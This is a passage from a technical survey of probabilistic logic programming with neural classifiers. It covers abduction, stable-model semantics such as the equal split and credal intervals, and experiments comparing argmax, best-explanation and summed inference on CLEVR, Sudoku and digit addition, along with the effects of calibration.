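When the ruptures have probabilities, the last column adds up to about 0.328, which is the probability of an eruption. If an eruption has occurred, the most probable state of the faults is a rupture along the southwest–northeast fault only, with a probability of 0.126 / 0.328 ≈ 0.38.

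Without probabilities on the ruptures, only the third column remains, and the solver assumes that both faults ruptured because that makes an eruption most probable. It applies no penalty for this assumption, however unlikely a double rupture may be.

Azzolini and colleagues write the task as follows. For a query $q$, constraints $IC$ and a set of abducibles $A$, find the smallest sets $\Delta \subseteq A$ that achieve

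$$\max_{\Delta \subseteq A} P(q, IC \mid \Delta)$$

"Smallest" here means that the solver drops a set if a proper subset achieves the same maximum. This keeps out assumptions that contribute nothing. Azzolini and colleagues justify this preference for smaller sets by saying that abduced information is only tentative.

If a constraint forbids ruptures along both faults at once, the best remaining value is 0.42. Assuming a rupture along either fault alone gives this value, so the solver returns two explanations. Constraints can also have probabilities. If this one applies with probability $\pi$, assuming both ruptures is worth $0.588 \times (1 - \pi)$, because that assumption violates the constraint in every world where it applies. Once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.29, that value falls below 0.42, and assuming a single rupture is better.

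The system computes this with a decision diagram, a circuit that branches on one variable at a time. It moves the abducibles to the top of the diagram, where it takes the maximum, and sums probabilities over the probabilistic facts below. With this order, the solver must choose one set of abducibles regardless of which probabilistic facts are true. If the probabilistic facts were at the top, the solver could choose a different set for each world, and the result would be too high.

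This version of abduction suits choices that a person can make. Azzolini and colleagues mention a commuter who wants to choose the streets with the lowest risk of an accident. The streets are abducibles, the accidents have probabilities, and a constraint allows only one route. It makes no sense to assign a probability to the commuter taking a particular street, because that is the decision to be made.

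Abducibles without probabilities don't suit a classifier's labels. If the `digit` atoms had no probabilities and someone reported that the sum is 4, then (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) would each make the sum certain. All three would tie, and the network's output would not affect the choice.

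## Constraints and rules that leave an outcome undefined

In the running example so far, all nine pairs of digits were possible and each pair had exactly one sum. Real programs often break one of these conditions. A constraint can make an assignment impossible, and rules that depend on each other's negation can give one assignment several sets of conclusions.

Suppose someone reports that the two images show different digits:

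```
false :- digit(image1, X), digit(image2, X).
```

The classifier's vectors are still (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Argmax labels both images 1, which the constraint forbids, so the program returns ⊥ instead of a sum. The search for the best explanation can no longer return (1, 1), so it returns (2, 1), the most probable remaining pair at 0.160, and the answer changes from 2 to 3. Summing probabilities over assignments also gives 3, instead of the previous 4.

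### Deleting assignments and renormalising

The constraint deletes the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which have a total probability of 0.200 + 0.096 + 0.056 = 0.352. The other six pairs add up to 0.648, and dividing by that number makes them add up to 1 again:

| Outcome | Before | After deletion | Divided by 0.648 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum is 2 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| sum is 3 | 0.280 | 0.280 | **0.432** |
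| sum is 4 | **0.316** | 0.220 | 0.340 |
| sum is 5 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.228 |
| sum is 6 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

This is the same conditional probability as for the burglar alarm, with the constraint as the observation. The division doesn't affect which sum is most probable. The sum 4 is no longer the most probable because the constraint rules out the pair (2, 2) but allows both explanations of the sum 3.

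Conditioning also changes the probabilities of the digits. For image 1, the probability of 1 falls from 0.40 to about 0.31, while those of 2 and 3 rise to about 0.35 each. The probability of 1 falls because 1 conflicts with the most probable digit in image 2. The two images are no longer independent, since a 1 in image 2 now rules out a 1 in image 1.

### What a large deletion means

After the division, the result no longer shows how much probability the constraint deleted. Suppose the network returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for both images. The same constraint then deletes 0.961 of the probability, and renormalising the rest gives the sums 3 and 4 a probability of about 0.50 each. Both sums now look plausible, even though each depends on at least one reading to which the network gave a probability of only 0.01.

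Either the network has confidently misread an image here, or the constraint is false. Conditioning treats the constraint as certain, so a misread image is the only explanation left. If the constraint applied with probability 0.95, the probability of two equal digits would still be about 0.55.

How much deletion is alarming depends on the constraint. An uninformative network that gives every digit a probability of 1/3 would lose 0.333, so the loss of 0.352 in the running example is unremarkable, but a loss of 0.961 is alarming. Argmax returns ⊥ in both cases, which is also a warning, but it doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a clear contradiction.

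A poor encoding can also delete much of the probability. Suppose the program represents the labels of image 1 as three independent yes-or-no facts and uses constraints to require exactly one digit. These constraints delete 0.552 of the probability, and renormalising gives 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25 instead of the network's 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. An annotated disjunction would delete nothing here and would keep the network's probabilities.

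### When one assignment has several stable models

The opposite problem arises when an assignment leaves a choice open. In an example by Rückschloß and Weitkämper, Anna and Kilian are drinking tea when the doorbell rings. Each of them answers the door if they hear the bell and the other one doesn't answer:

```
2/3::anna_hears.
3/4::kilian_hears.
anna_answers :- anna_hears, \+ kilian_answers.
kilian_answers :- kilian_hears, \+ anna_answers.
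```

The last two rules form a cycle through negation. If only one person hears the bell, that person answers. If both hear it, the rules allow either to answer but don't determine which.

Answer set programming makes this precise with stable models. To test whether a set of atoms is a stable model, we assume that exactly those atoms are true. We then delete every rule whose body negates one of them and remove the remaining negations from the other rules. The set is a stable model if the resulting program derives exactly the atoms in the set.

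Suppose Anna and Kilian both hear the bell. If we assume that only Anna answers, we delete Kilian's rule because it requires that Anna doesn't answer. Anna's rule loses its negation and derives that she answers, so this set is stable. By symmetry, the set in which only Kilian answers is also stable. If we assume that both answer, we delete both rules and can't derive that either answers. If we assume that neither answers, the rules derive that both do. Neither of these last two sets is stable.

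| Who hears the bell | Probability | Stable models |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/12 | nobody answers |
| only Anna | 1/6 | Anna answers |
| only Kilian | 1/4 | Kilian answers |
| both | 1/2 | Anna answers, or Kilian answers |

ProbLog doesn't accept such a program, because it requires each assignment to determine the truth value of every other atom. Answer set programmers often use cycles like this one deliberately, to express open choices.

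The most probable assignment, in which both hear the bell, doesn't determine who answers. It counts as an explanation of Anna answering only if it is enough for her to answer in at least one stable model. If she must answer in every stable model, the best explanation is that only Anna heard the bell, which has a probability of 1/6.

### Splitting the probability equally

The simplest way to get a single number is to divide an assignment's probability equally among its stable models. If $n(E)$ is the number of stable models of assignment $E$, and $n_q(E)$ is the number in which $q$ is true, then

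$$P(q) = \sum_E P(E)\, \frac{n_q(E)}{n(E)}$$

Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, and Kilian with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Yang and colleagues use this definition in NeurASP. Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) use it in *SMProbLog*, their extension of ProbLog, and justify it by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed distribution that fits what is known. The program has no information favouring one model over another, so they treat the models as equally probable.

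Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, introduced P-log, a language that combines answer set programming with causal Bayesian networks. Sources differ on how it handles several models. Rückschloß and Weitkämper call the equal split the P-log semantics. But Totis, Kimmig and De Raedt, in *smProbLog*, an earlier paper on their system, say that P-log normalises over all models at once, by giving each model the full probability of its assignment and then dividing by the total.

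The two methods give different results for the doorbell program. The total over all five models is 3/2, because the case in which both hear the bell counts twice. Normalising over all models raises the probability that Anna hears the bell from 2/3 to 7/9, although no rule in the program affects her hearing. Splitting each assignment's probability equally among its models leaves the probabilities of the abducibles as the programmer wrote them.

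It can still go wrong for outcomes. Rückschloß and Weitkämper continue the story at Halloween. Martina and Lukas are at the door asking for sweets, and there is one bar of chocolate in the house. They get it only if Anna answers, and then one of them eats it:

```
lukas_eats :- anna_answers, \+ martina_eats.
martina_eats :- anna_answers, \+ lukas_eats.
```

If both Anna and Kilian hear the bell, there are now three stable models: Kilian answers, or Anna answers and Lukas eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and Martina eats it. Each gets a third of the 1/2 probability, or 1/6. Anna's probability of answering is now 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, up from 5/12.

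Who is likely to open the door therefore depends on what might happen to the chocolate afterwards. With ten children competing for the bar, the probability that Anna answers would be about 0.62. The same error affects interventions. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, one of Anna's two models disappears, and the probability that Anna answers falls back to 5/12.

This violates causal irrelevance, which holds for stratified programs (those without cycles through negation). To restore it, Rückschloß and Weitkämper apply the equal split in causal order. Their semantics groups atoms that depend on each other in a cycle, then works through the groups from causes to effects:

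1. The abducibles determine who hears the bell. Both do with probability 1/2.
2. The first group determines who answers. In that case Anna and Kilian get 1/4 each.
3. The second group determines who eats the chocolate. Anna's 1/4 becomes 1/8 for Lukas and 1/8 for Martina.

Anna again answers with probability 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/12, whatever happens to the chocolate. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that their semantics satisfies causal irrelevance in general and agrees with the equal split on stratified programs.

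Within a group, however, the split is as arbitrary as before, and this matters for programs that use networks. Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *dPASP*, combine several networks, each of which recognises one digit. Their rules choose one of the digits or the label "novel". A simplified version with two networks looks like this:

```
class(1) :- concept(1), \+ class(2), \+ novel.
class(2) :- concept(2), \+ class(1), \+ novel.
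novel :- \+ class(1), \+ class(2).
```

Here `concept(1)` means that the first network recognises its digit. Suppose the first network recognises its digit with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability that neither recognises the image is then 0.04. But `novel` also appears in a stable model when one or both networks recognise the image, and the equal split among stable models gives it a probability of 0.43, ahead of class 1 at 0.36 and class 2 at 0.21. The causal order doesn't help because all three labels belong to the same group.

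The ranking of the two classes is still sensible, and Geh and colleagues query only the classes. Their three-network version reached an accuracy of 0.98 on images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, while the individual networks reached 0.93 to 0.97 on their yes-or-no tasks. A program can therefore rank labels well under the equal split even when its probabilities depend heavily on how the programmer wrote the rules.

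### Intervals instead of a single number

The credal semantics leaves the split open and calculates the lowest and highest probability that any split would give. Thomas Lukasiewicz proposed it in 2005. Cozman and Mauá adopt it in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* and give a simple procedure for calculating the two bounds. For each assignment, the procedure finds all stable models. If the outcome is true in every one of them, it adds the assignment's probability to both bounds. If the outcome is true in only some, it adds the probability to the upper bound alone.

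Anna answers in every model when only she hears the bell, and in one of two models when both do. Her probability of answering is therefore between 1/6 and 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Kilian's is between 1/4 and 3/4. The equal split always gives a value inside the interval. Because the two intervals overlap, this semantics doesn't determine who is more likely to answer. The chocolate rules don't change either interval, because they add models without changing whether Anna or Kilian answers in all, some or none of them.

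An interval can shrink to a single number when the open choice doesn't affect the outcome being queried. Someone opens the door in both models of the last row, so the probability that the door opens is exactly 11/12. Conversely, an observation can produce an interval for an abducible that had an exact probability. If Kilian answers, the probability that Anna heard the bell is between 0 and 2/3, depending on how often Kilian answers when both hear it. With the equal split, it is 1/2.

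Cozman and Mauá argue that a semantics should give the tightest bounds that follow from the program, without further assumptions. Their example program colours a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match. Its stable models are the valid colourings, and Cozman and Mauá see no reason to assign these probabilities when nothing in the program favours one over another. Geh and colleagues add that splitting probability equally among stable models makes it impossible to tell a measured probability from one that only reflects an open choice.

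This is a good argument for reporting intervals, but a system that must choose one label still needs a way to break ties. The intervals can also be too wide to use. In the two-network program, "novel" has a probability between 0.04 and 1, and class 1 has a probability between 0 and 0.9.

Cozman and Mauá also consider the well-founded semantics, which gives each assignment a single model but allows atoms to be undefined. When both people hear the bell, it leaves "Anna answers" and "Kilian answers" undefined, and therefore "the door opens" too, even though the door would open whichever of them answered. "The door opens" is true with probability 5/12 and undefined with probability 1/2. Cozman and Mauá object that probability should already express uncertainty about whether something is true, so it is unclear what a probability of being undefined adds.

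### When an assignment has no stable model

A cycle through negation can also leave an assignment without any stable model. Totis and colleagues give the example of a barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. If Bob is both the barber and a villager, he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. When the facts "Bob is the barber" and "Bob is a villager" each have a probability of 0.5, the program is contradictory with probability 0.25.

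The credal semantics is undefined for the whole program if even one assignment has no stable model. Cozman and Mauá call this an annoyance but consider it acceptable for contradictory programs. Yang and colleagues also require at least one stable model per assignment. Their Sudoku program breaks this requirement if it is read strictly, since the program's constraints exclude boards with repeated digits. This causes no problem when the system only looks for the most probable valid board.

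Rückschloß and Weitkämper exclude contradictory assignments because information would flow backwards from effects to causes if a contradiction among the effects made an assignment impossible. This objection doesn't apply to the digit constraint if that constraint is an observation about the images, since observations are supposed to change beliefs about causes.

In the 2023 version of their system, Totis and colleagues keep the probability of contradictory assignments and report it separately. Every atom in such an assignment gets a third value, "inconsistent", and the total probability of these assignments is the program's degree of inconsistency. In one example, virologists, newspapers and Facebook make claims about a vaccine that can't all be accepted together. Someone trusts these sources with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, so the program's degree of inconsistency is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3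 = 0.189.

Geh and colleagues' system, dPASP, lets the user choose between the equal split, the credal semantics and Totis and colleagues' treatment of contradictions. It also offers the least undefined stable (L-stable) semantics, which leaves only the atoms involved in a contradiction undefined.

They compare Totis and colleagues' semantics with the L-stable semantics on a program about four people in which smoking can cause asthma and people with asthma don't smoke. Under Totis and colleagues' semantics, whether a person smokes is undefined with probability 0.2223 for all four, because one person's contradiction affects every atom. Under L-stable, this probability ranges from 0.0599 to 0.1548 across the four people.

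The choice can change the answer in the digit program as well. Its constraint can take the form of a contradictory rule:

```
clash :- digit(image1, X), digit(image2, X), \+ clash.
```

If the digits are equal, `clash` is true exactly when it is false, so there is no stable model. The possible treatments give these results:

| Treatment of equal digits | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 | Sum 5 | Sum 6 | Undefined |
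|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totis and colleagues | 0 | **0.280** | 0.220 | 0.148 | 0 | all atoms, 0.352 |
| the same, then renormalised | 0 | **0.432** | 0.340 | 0.228 | 0 | none |
| L-stable | 0.200 | 0.280 | **0.316** | 0.148 | 0.056 | only `clash`, 0.352 |

The first row still shows the deleted probability. In dPASP, the user can get the second row by conditioning on the atoms being defined, which is the same as conditioning on the constraint. Under L-stable, the contradiction affects only `clash`, and the sums keep the probabilities they had without the constraint. The most probable sum is then 4 again, partly because of the pair (2, 2), which the constraint was meant to exclude.

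## Whether keeping the alternatives gives better answers

The three approaches disagree about the two digits because the classifier's confidence in both is unusually low. If its confidence were higher, the approaches would usually agree, so the practical benefit of keeping the alternatives depends on how often the approaches disagree and which one is right when they do.

If the network's probabilities were exactly right, summing over the alternatives would give the best answers, because it picks the outcome most likely to be correct. The probabilities from real networks may be wrong, so experiments are needed to tell whether summing helps.

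### Top labels and choice rules on CLEVR

Eiter and colleagues ran an early test in 2022 with their visual question answering system. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres with questions such as "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" The researchers used the small structured program that CLEVR supplies for each question, so mistakes could come from misreading the picture but not the question.

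An object detector was trained on 4,000 pictures for 25, 50 or 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Each version was tested with different box thresholds, the minimum confidence at which the system accepts that there is an object at all. The table gives the percentage of 15,000 questions answered correctly. The last column is the total running time in seconds for the weakest detector at a box threshold of 0.25.

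| System | 25 epochs, box 0.25 | 25 epochs, box 0.50 | 50 epochs, box 0.25 | 50 epochs, box 0.50 | 200 epochs, box 0.25 | 200 epochs, box 0.50 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top label only | 64.39 | 42.33 | 92.93 | 82.79 | 97.01 | 95.05 | 84 |
| choice rules, α = 2 | 84.09 | 82.65 | 93.17 | 92.56 | 96.94 | 96.71 | 154 |
| NeurASP, all 96 labels | 86.09 | 84.87 | 96.74 | 96.17 | 98.53 | 98.20 | 9,149 |
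| NeurASP, top label | 75.63 | 53.12 | 95.78 | 88.21 | 98.33 | 96.87 | 3,114 |
| ProbLog, three labels | 83.84 | 81.97 | 96.25 | 95.27 | 98.33 | 97.85 | 6,235 |

With the weakest detector, the choice rules added 20 percentage points at one box threshold and 40 at the other. With the best detector at a box threshold of 0.25, they lost 0.07 points, or about ten questions. This small loss is the one exception in Eiter and colleagues' figures to their statement that the choice rules did better in every setting.

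Using the choice rules took less than twice as long as using the top labels, because the cut-off removed most of the 96 labels before the solver started. NeurASP kept all 96, answered a little more accurately and took about 60 times as long as the choice rules. Loosening the cut-off from α = 2 to α = 2.5 raised the time with the weakest detector from 154 to 3,656 seconds. With the better detectors, the time stayed near 130 seconds because their scores vary less and few extra labels passed. These times are for the 2022 software, and Rader and Russo have since worked on speeding up NeurASP.

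### Where the gain on CLEVR came from

A question can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. For the weakest detector at a box threshold of 0.25, the split was:

| | correct | wrong | no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| top label only | 64.39 | 17.60 | 18.01 |
| choice rules, α = 0.5 | 74.12 | 12.29 | 13.59 |
| choice rules, α = 2 | 84.09 | 13.52 | 2.39 |
| NeurASP, all 96 labels | 86.09 | 13.88 | 0.03 |

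When α was raised from 0.5 to 2, the system answered another 11.2 per cent of the questions. About nine in ten of these new answers were right, but the share of wrong answers also rose slightly. The extra labels helped almost entirely on questions the program would otherwise have left unanswered, and rarely corrected wrong answers produced by the top labels. This fits how the solver works, since it departs from the top labels only when a rule forces it to.

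NeurASP relabels objects here because of the constraint that every question must have an answer. This is true of CLEVR by design, so the constraint gives the system information that the picture doesn't contain. Outside CLEVR, people do ask about red objects in pictures that have none. With all 96 labels available, NeurASP can nearly always relabel something as red and answer anyway, and it left only 0.03 per cent of the CLEVR questions unanswered. A fair test for everyday use would include questions whose correct answer is "there isn't one", and the extra labels might then make its answers worse.

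The runs with top labels and with choice rules may also have differed in more than their labels. A choice rule always includes the top label among its candidates, so the solver can still reach any answer that follows from the top labels. Adding candidates alone therefore can't increase the number of unanswered questions. Yet with the 200-epoch detector at a box threshold of 0.25, the share of unanswered questions rose from 1.88 per cent with top labels to 2.05 per cent with choice rules.

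The 40-point gain is also odd. At a box threshold of 0.50, the weakest detector found only 44 per cent of the objects, although 97 per cent of its detections were correct. A choice rule can change an object's label but can't add an object that the detector missed, so perhaps the version with choice rules received more boxes. Comparing α = 0.5 with α = 2 avoids this problem because both use choice rules, and the gain in that comparison is about 10 points at either box threshold.

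NeurASP's top-label run is a doubtful baseline for a different reason. Its results should match the first row of the main table, but it answered 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly and left only 0.87 per cent unanswered. For this run, Eiter and colleagues set the probability of every label except the top one to zero. But the formula they took from NeurASP's code caps the penalty at 5,000, so labels with probability zero may still have been available at that penalty.

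These results don't test whether it helps to add up the probabilities of readings that lead to the same answer. The choice rules and NeurASP take their answer from the single best reading of the picture. For ProbLog, the researchers mention only the "most plausible answer" and don't specify whether they added up these probabilities to find it. ProbLog also received only the three highest-scoring labels for each object, because 96 were too many for the hardware. The missing labels alone could explain why it was slightly less accurate than NeurASP.

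### Sudoku boards with misread digits

The rules constrain the possible readings much more in Sudoku, because every digit restricts many others. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to read pictures of Sudoku boards and counted how many test boards it read without mistakes. Then, without changing the network, they used NeurASP to choose the most probable reading that satisfies the rules.

| Training boards | network alone | no repeated digits | board must also have a solution |
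|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 17 | 31% | 62% | 80% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 21 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third column uses only the rule that no digit repeats in a row, column or three-by-three box. The fourth also requires that the board can be completed. Each rule corrects errors that the weaker version missed, and there is no gain when the network makes no mistakes.

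*Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test on 3,000 boards with handwritten digits. The test used a constraint solver instead of a logic program but compared the same two inputs, the top label for each image and the whole probability vector. The network read 94.75 per cent of the digits correctly. With top labels, the solver completed 14.67 per cent of the boards correctly. With the vectors, it searched for the most probable valid board and got 92.33 per cent right.

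The low figure for top labels is to be expected. A board has 36.2 given digits on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of reading them all correctly would be $0.9475^{36.2} \approx 0.14$. By the same calculation, a stronger network that reads 99.38 per cent of digits correctly should read 80 per cent of the boards without error, and the solver completed 80.1 per cent. Searching over the vectors raised that to 99.5 per cent. So keeping the alternatives can improve the answers to problems that combine many inputs, even with a very good classifier, provided that the rules are strict enough to expose a mistake.

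Using only the top labels makes errors easier for the user to notice, because a misread digit usually makes the board unsolvable. With the weaker network, this method found no solution for 84.43 per cent of the boards and a wrong one for only 0.9 per cent. The search over full vectors always returned a valid board, but 7.67 per cent of those boards were wrong, with nothing to identify them as wrong.

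Mulamba and colleagues also limited the search to the $k$ most probable digits for each image. For this test they added the rule that a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, and that rule alone fixed 18 more boards. The column of wrong boards below is the total minus the other two columns.

| k | correct | no solution | wrong board | seconds per board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.67% | 84.60% | 0.73% | 0.03 |
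| 2 | 55.43% | 34.20% | 10.37% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 77.17% | 0.20% | 22.63% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 86.33% | 0% | 13.67% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 91.60% | 0% | 8.40% | 0.38 |
| 9 | 92.90% | 0% | 7.10% | 0.80 |

Keeping three candidates per image is the worst choice for avoiding unnoticed errors, because the correct digit is often missing from the list but the solver can nearly always build a valid board without it. A designer who shortens the lists to save time should therefore look at the wrong answers as well as the correct ones.

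However, Sudoku can't show whether using the full distribution gives better answers than using only the best explanation. A completed board fixes every given digit, so each solution matches exactly one reading of the digits, and summing over a solution's readings gives the same result as taking the best one.

### Summing compared with the best reading

The closest thing to a three-way comparison comes from van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*. Their network doesn't return an independent vector for each digit. It fills in the digits step by step, taking those already chosen into account, so it can represent the belief that two digits are "either 0 and 1, or 1 and 0". The researchers drew 1,000 readings of each pair of images from the trained network and turned them into an answer in several ways, three of which match the approaches compared here:

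- Run the program on every sampled reading and report the most frequent outcome. This approximates summing over all assignments.
- Find the most frequent complete reading and run the program on that. This corresponds to the best explanation.
- Find the most frequent value of each digit separately and run the program on the result, which is what argmax does.

They tested this on two variants of digit addition, called MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, which leave room for several readings of the digits that fit the training data equally well. The percentages of correct sums for one version of the network were:

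| Test data | most frequent outcome | best complete reading | each digit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, similar to training | 99.12 | 98.87 | 60.16 |
| Half, different from training | 28.45 | 28.46 | 33.15 |
| Even-Odd, similar to training | 98.65 | 97.94 | 25.14 |
| Even-Odd, different from training | 0.02 | 0.18 | 5.39 |

On familiar data, summing beat the best reading by less than one point. In a second version of the network, trained with a slightly different objective, the best reading beat summing by similarly small amounts (99.26 to 99.12, and 98.10 to 97.52). On the other benchmarks, the other methods did about as well as summing, or at most marginally worse. These results show no sign of a large benefit from adding up readings once the system has a good joint reading.

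Choosing each digit separately did far worse on familiar data. Suppose the network assigns probability one half each to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both sum to 1. Each digit on its own is then a tie between 0 and 1, and if both ties are broken the same way, the result is (0, 0) or (1, 1), which has probability zero. This failure occurs only when the digits are dependent. With independent vectors and no constraints, the most likely labels for the individual digits together form the most likely complete reading, so the large gap in the table isn't evidence against argmax in DeepProbLog or NeurASP.

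The order reversed on data unlike the training set. With the second version of the network, choosing digits separately got 44.11 per cent of the unfamiliar Half sums right, while taking the most frequent outcome got 10.95 per cent. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the digits in the training data depended strongly on each other. A network that has learned such a pattern will also apply it to pairs that don't follow it, so choosing digits separately helps there because it ignores the pattern.

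Summing can change decisions in both directions even when the facts are independent. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) describes a surveillance-video system that can apply the same rules to definite facts or to ProbLog facts. One rule starts the activity "moving together" when two people walk close to each other in the same direction. In the paper's example, a detector reports that Mike is walking with probability 0.70 and Sarah with 0.46, so the rule starts the activity with probability 0.70 × 0.46 ≈ 0.32. Twenty frames later the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.58, so the rule starts it at that point with probability 0.69 × 0.58 ≈ 0.40. The probability that the activity has started at least once is then 1 − 0.68 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59.

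If Sarah's probability had stayed at 0.46, a cut-off of 0.5 would never have detected the activity, however long the two walked side by side. Summing would have passed 0.5 at the second chance. Adding conditions to the rule has the opposite effect and lowers the summed probability, as the twenty conditions did in the building inspection. Summing therefore favours activities with few conditions and many chances to start, and it is more accurate only if the separate chances are independent.

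### A test that could decide the matter

Most recent experiments compare whole systems. For example, in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025) kept the logic fixed and replaced the network that finds digits in an image. Accuracy on new combinations of digits rose from 35.76 to 90.00 per cent. Both systems sum over the alternatives, so the comparison doesn't show whether summing helped.

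For logic programs that take their facts from language models, there seems to be no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that keeps the model and the rules fixed and varies only what the model passes to the rules. Some systems, such as *OrLog* (2026), could support one. To answer a search query with several conditions, *OrLog* gives ProbLog the probability that each candidate meets each condition, then ranks the candidates by the probability that they satisfy the whole query. Definite facts would only separate the candidates that satisfy the query from those that don't, so a ranking task favors probabilities, and a test of accuracy should ask for one answer instead.

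To test whether keeping the alternatives gives better answers, researchers would freeze one network and one set of rules under which most outcomes have several explanations. They would then answer every question from the top labels, from the best assignment and from the full sum, under the same constraints. With a language model, they could sample many translations of the same text and compare the solver's conclusion from the most frequent translation with its most frequent conclusion across all of them. They should count wrong answers and refusals separately, since the experiments on CLEVR and Sudoku show that a method can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

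The test also has to be large, because only inputs on which the methods disagree help to compare them. If every disagreement were like the running example, where summing is right with probability 0.316 and the best assignment with probability 0.200, it would take about 150 disagreements for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If the methods disagree on one input in a hundred, that means 15,000 inputs, as many as Eiter and colleagues used. Disagreements would be rarer still with a well-trained digit classifier, so the standard addition task is poorly suited to detecting the difference.

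## Whether network scores can serve as independent probabilities

Summing over assignments picks the outcome most likely to be right only if the network's scores behave like probabilities. In the running example, this requires two things, neither of which softmax guarantees. Images that get 0.40 for the digit 1 must show a 1 about 40 per cent of the time, and multiplying that 0.40 by the 0.50 from image 2 must give the right probability for the pair.

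### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.7, for instance, 70 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines as

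$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[\,|\,\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat{Y} \mid P = p) - p\,|\,\big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the network's top label, $Y$ is the correct label and $P$ is the probability the network assigns to its top label. To estimate the ECE, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A bin with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70 has a gap of 0.20.

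A calibrated network can still be useless. For example, if the three digits are equally common, a network that assigns each one a probability of 1/3 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help identify the digit.

To see how much calibration matters, suppose that we cube every score in the running example and divide by the total so that each vector adds up to 1 again. Image 1 changes from (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) to about (0.54, 0.28, 0.18), and image 2 from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to about (0.78, 0.17, 0.05). The top label is still 1 for both images, so argmax still gives the sum 2. The summed probabilities change a lot:

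| | sum 2 | sum 3 | sum 4 | sum 5 | sum 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original scores | 0.20 | 0.28 | **0.32** | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| cubed scores | **0.42** | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The most probable sum changes from 4 to 2. The better answer depends on which set of scores is calibrated, and that cannot be determined from the rules.

Cubing is a special case of temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a network. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes the method as dividing all raw scores by one positive number $T$ before applying softmax, and fitting $T$ on separate labelled data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the vector and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it, but the order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Cubing corresponds to $T = 1/3$. If the network had returned the cubed vectors and they were overconfident, $T = 3$ would restore the uncubed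 ones.

The ECE also covers only the top label, while summing needs calibrated probabilities for the other labels too. In the running example, the sum 4 gets 0.140 of its 0.316 from reading image 1 as a 3, the network's last choice. A network can have an ECE of zero and still assign miscalibrated probabilities to its second and third choices.

Multiplying all of an object's scores by the same number is harmless only if the program chooses exactly one label per object. If we double all three scores for image 1, to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.56, the weight of every pair of digits doubles, because every pair uses exactly one label for image 1. All five sums double too, so neither ranking changes, and dividing by the total restores the original probabilities. The scores for such an object therefore don't need to add up to 1. A yes-or-no fact has weights $p$ and $1 - p$, so doubling $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6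 lowers the other weight from 0.7 to 0.4 and makes the fact more likely to be true than false.

### How errors in the scores reach the outcome

Habib and colleagues give a formula for the effect of small errors. If $p^*$ are the ideal probabilities, $\hat p$ the network's, and $Q$ the probability of the outcome, then

$$Q(\hat p) - Q(p^*) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial Q}{\partial p_k}\,(\hat p_k - p^*_k)$$

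An error in an input probability affects the outcome's probability in proportion to how strongly the outcome depends on that input probability. For example, if a network's probability that image 1 is a 3 is 0.05 too high and its probability that image 1 is a 1 is 0.05 too low, the probability that the sum is 4 will be only 0.015 too high.

Conditioning on an improbable observation can magnify errors, because it divides by the observation's probability. When both images had the vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the constraint that the digits differ left only 0.039 of the probability, and the sums 3 and 4 got about 0.50 each. If image 1 should really have been (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the correct figures are 0.62 and 0.37. An error of half a percentage point in two scores becomes one of about 12 points in the probability of each sum. Better training can reduce the original error, but Habib and colleagues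 point out that it can't remove the division.

Habib and colleagues also measured errors in outcomes. In one test, networks recognised an object's shape, size and colour with accuracies of 0.889, 0.987 and 1.000 and calibration gaps of 0.046, 0.026 and 0.001. Rules then determined, for example, whether the object could be stacked if it had a different shape. The shape network had the largest gap, but it didn't affect these answers because the question supplied the shape. Two of the four outcomes had no error. The other two depended on size for some shapes, and their root-mean-square errors were 0.058 and 0.082. Habib and colleagues attribute these errors to calibration, but they measured them against the true outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.9 differs from the true outcome by at least 0.1, so the figures mix poor calibration with ordinary uncertainty.

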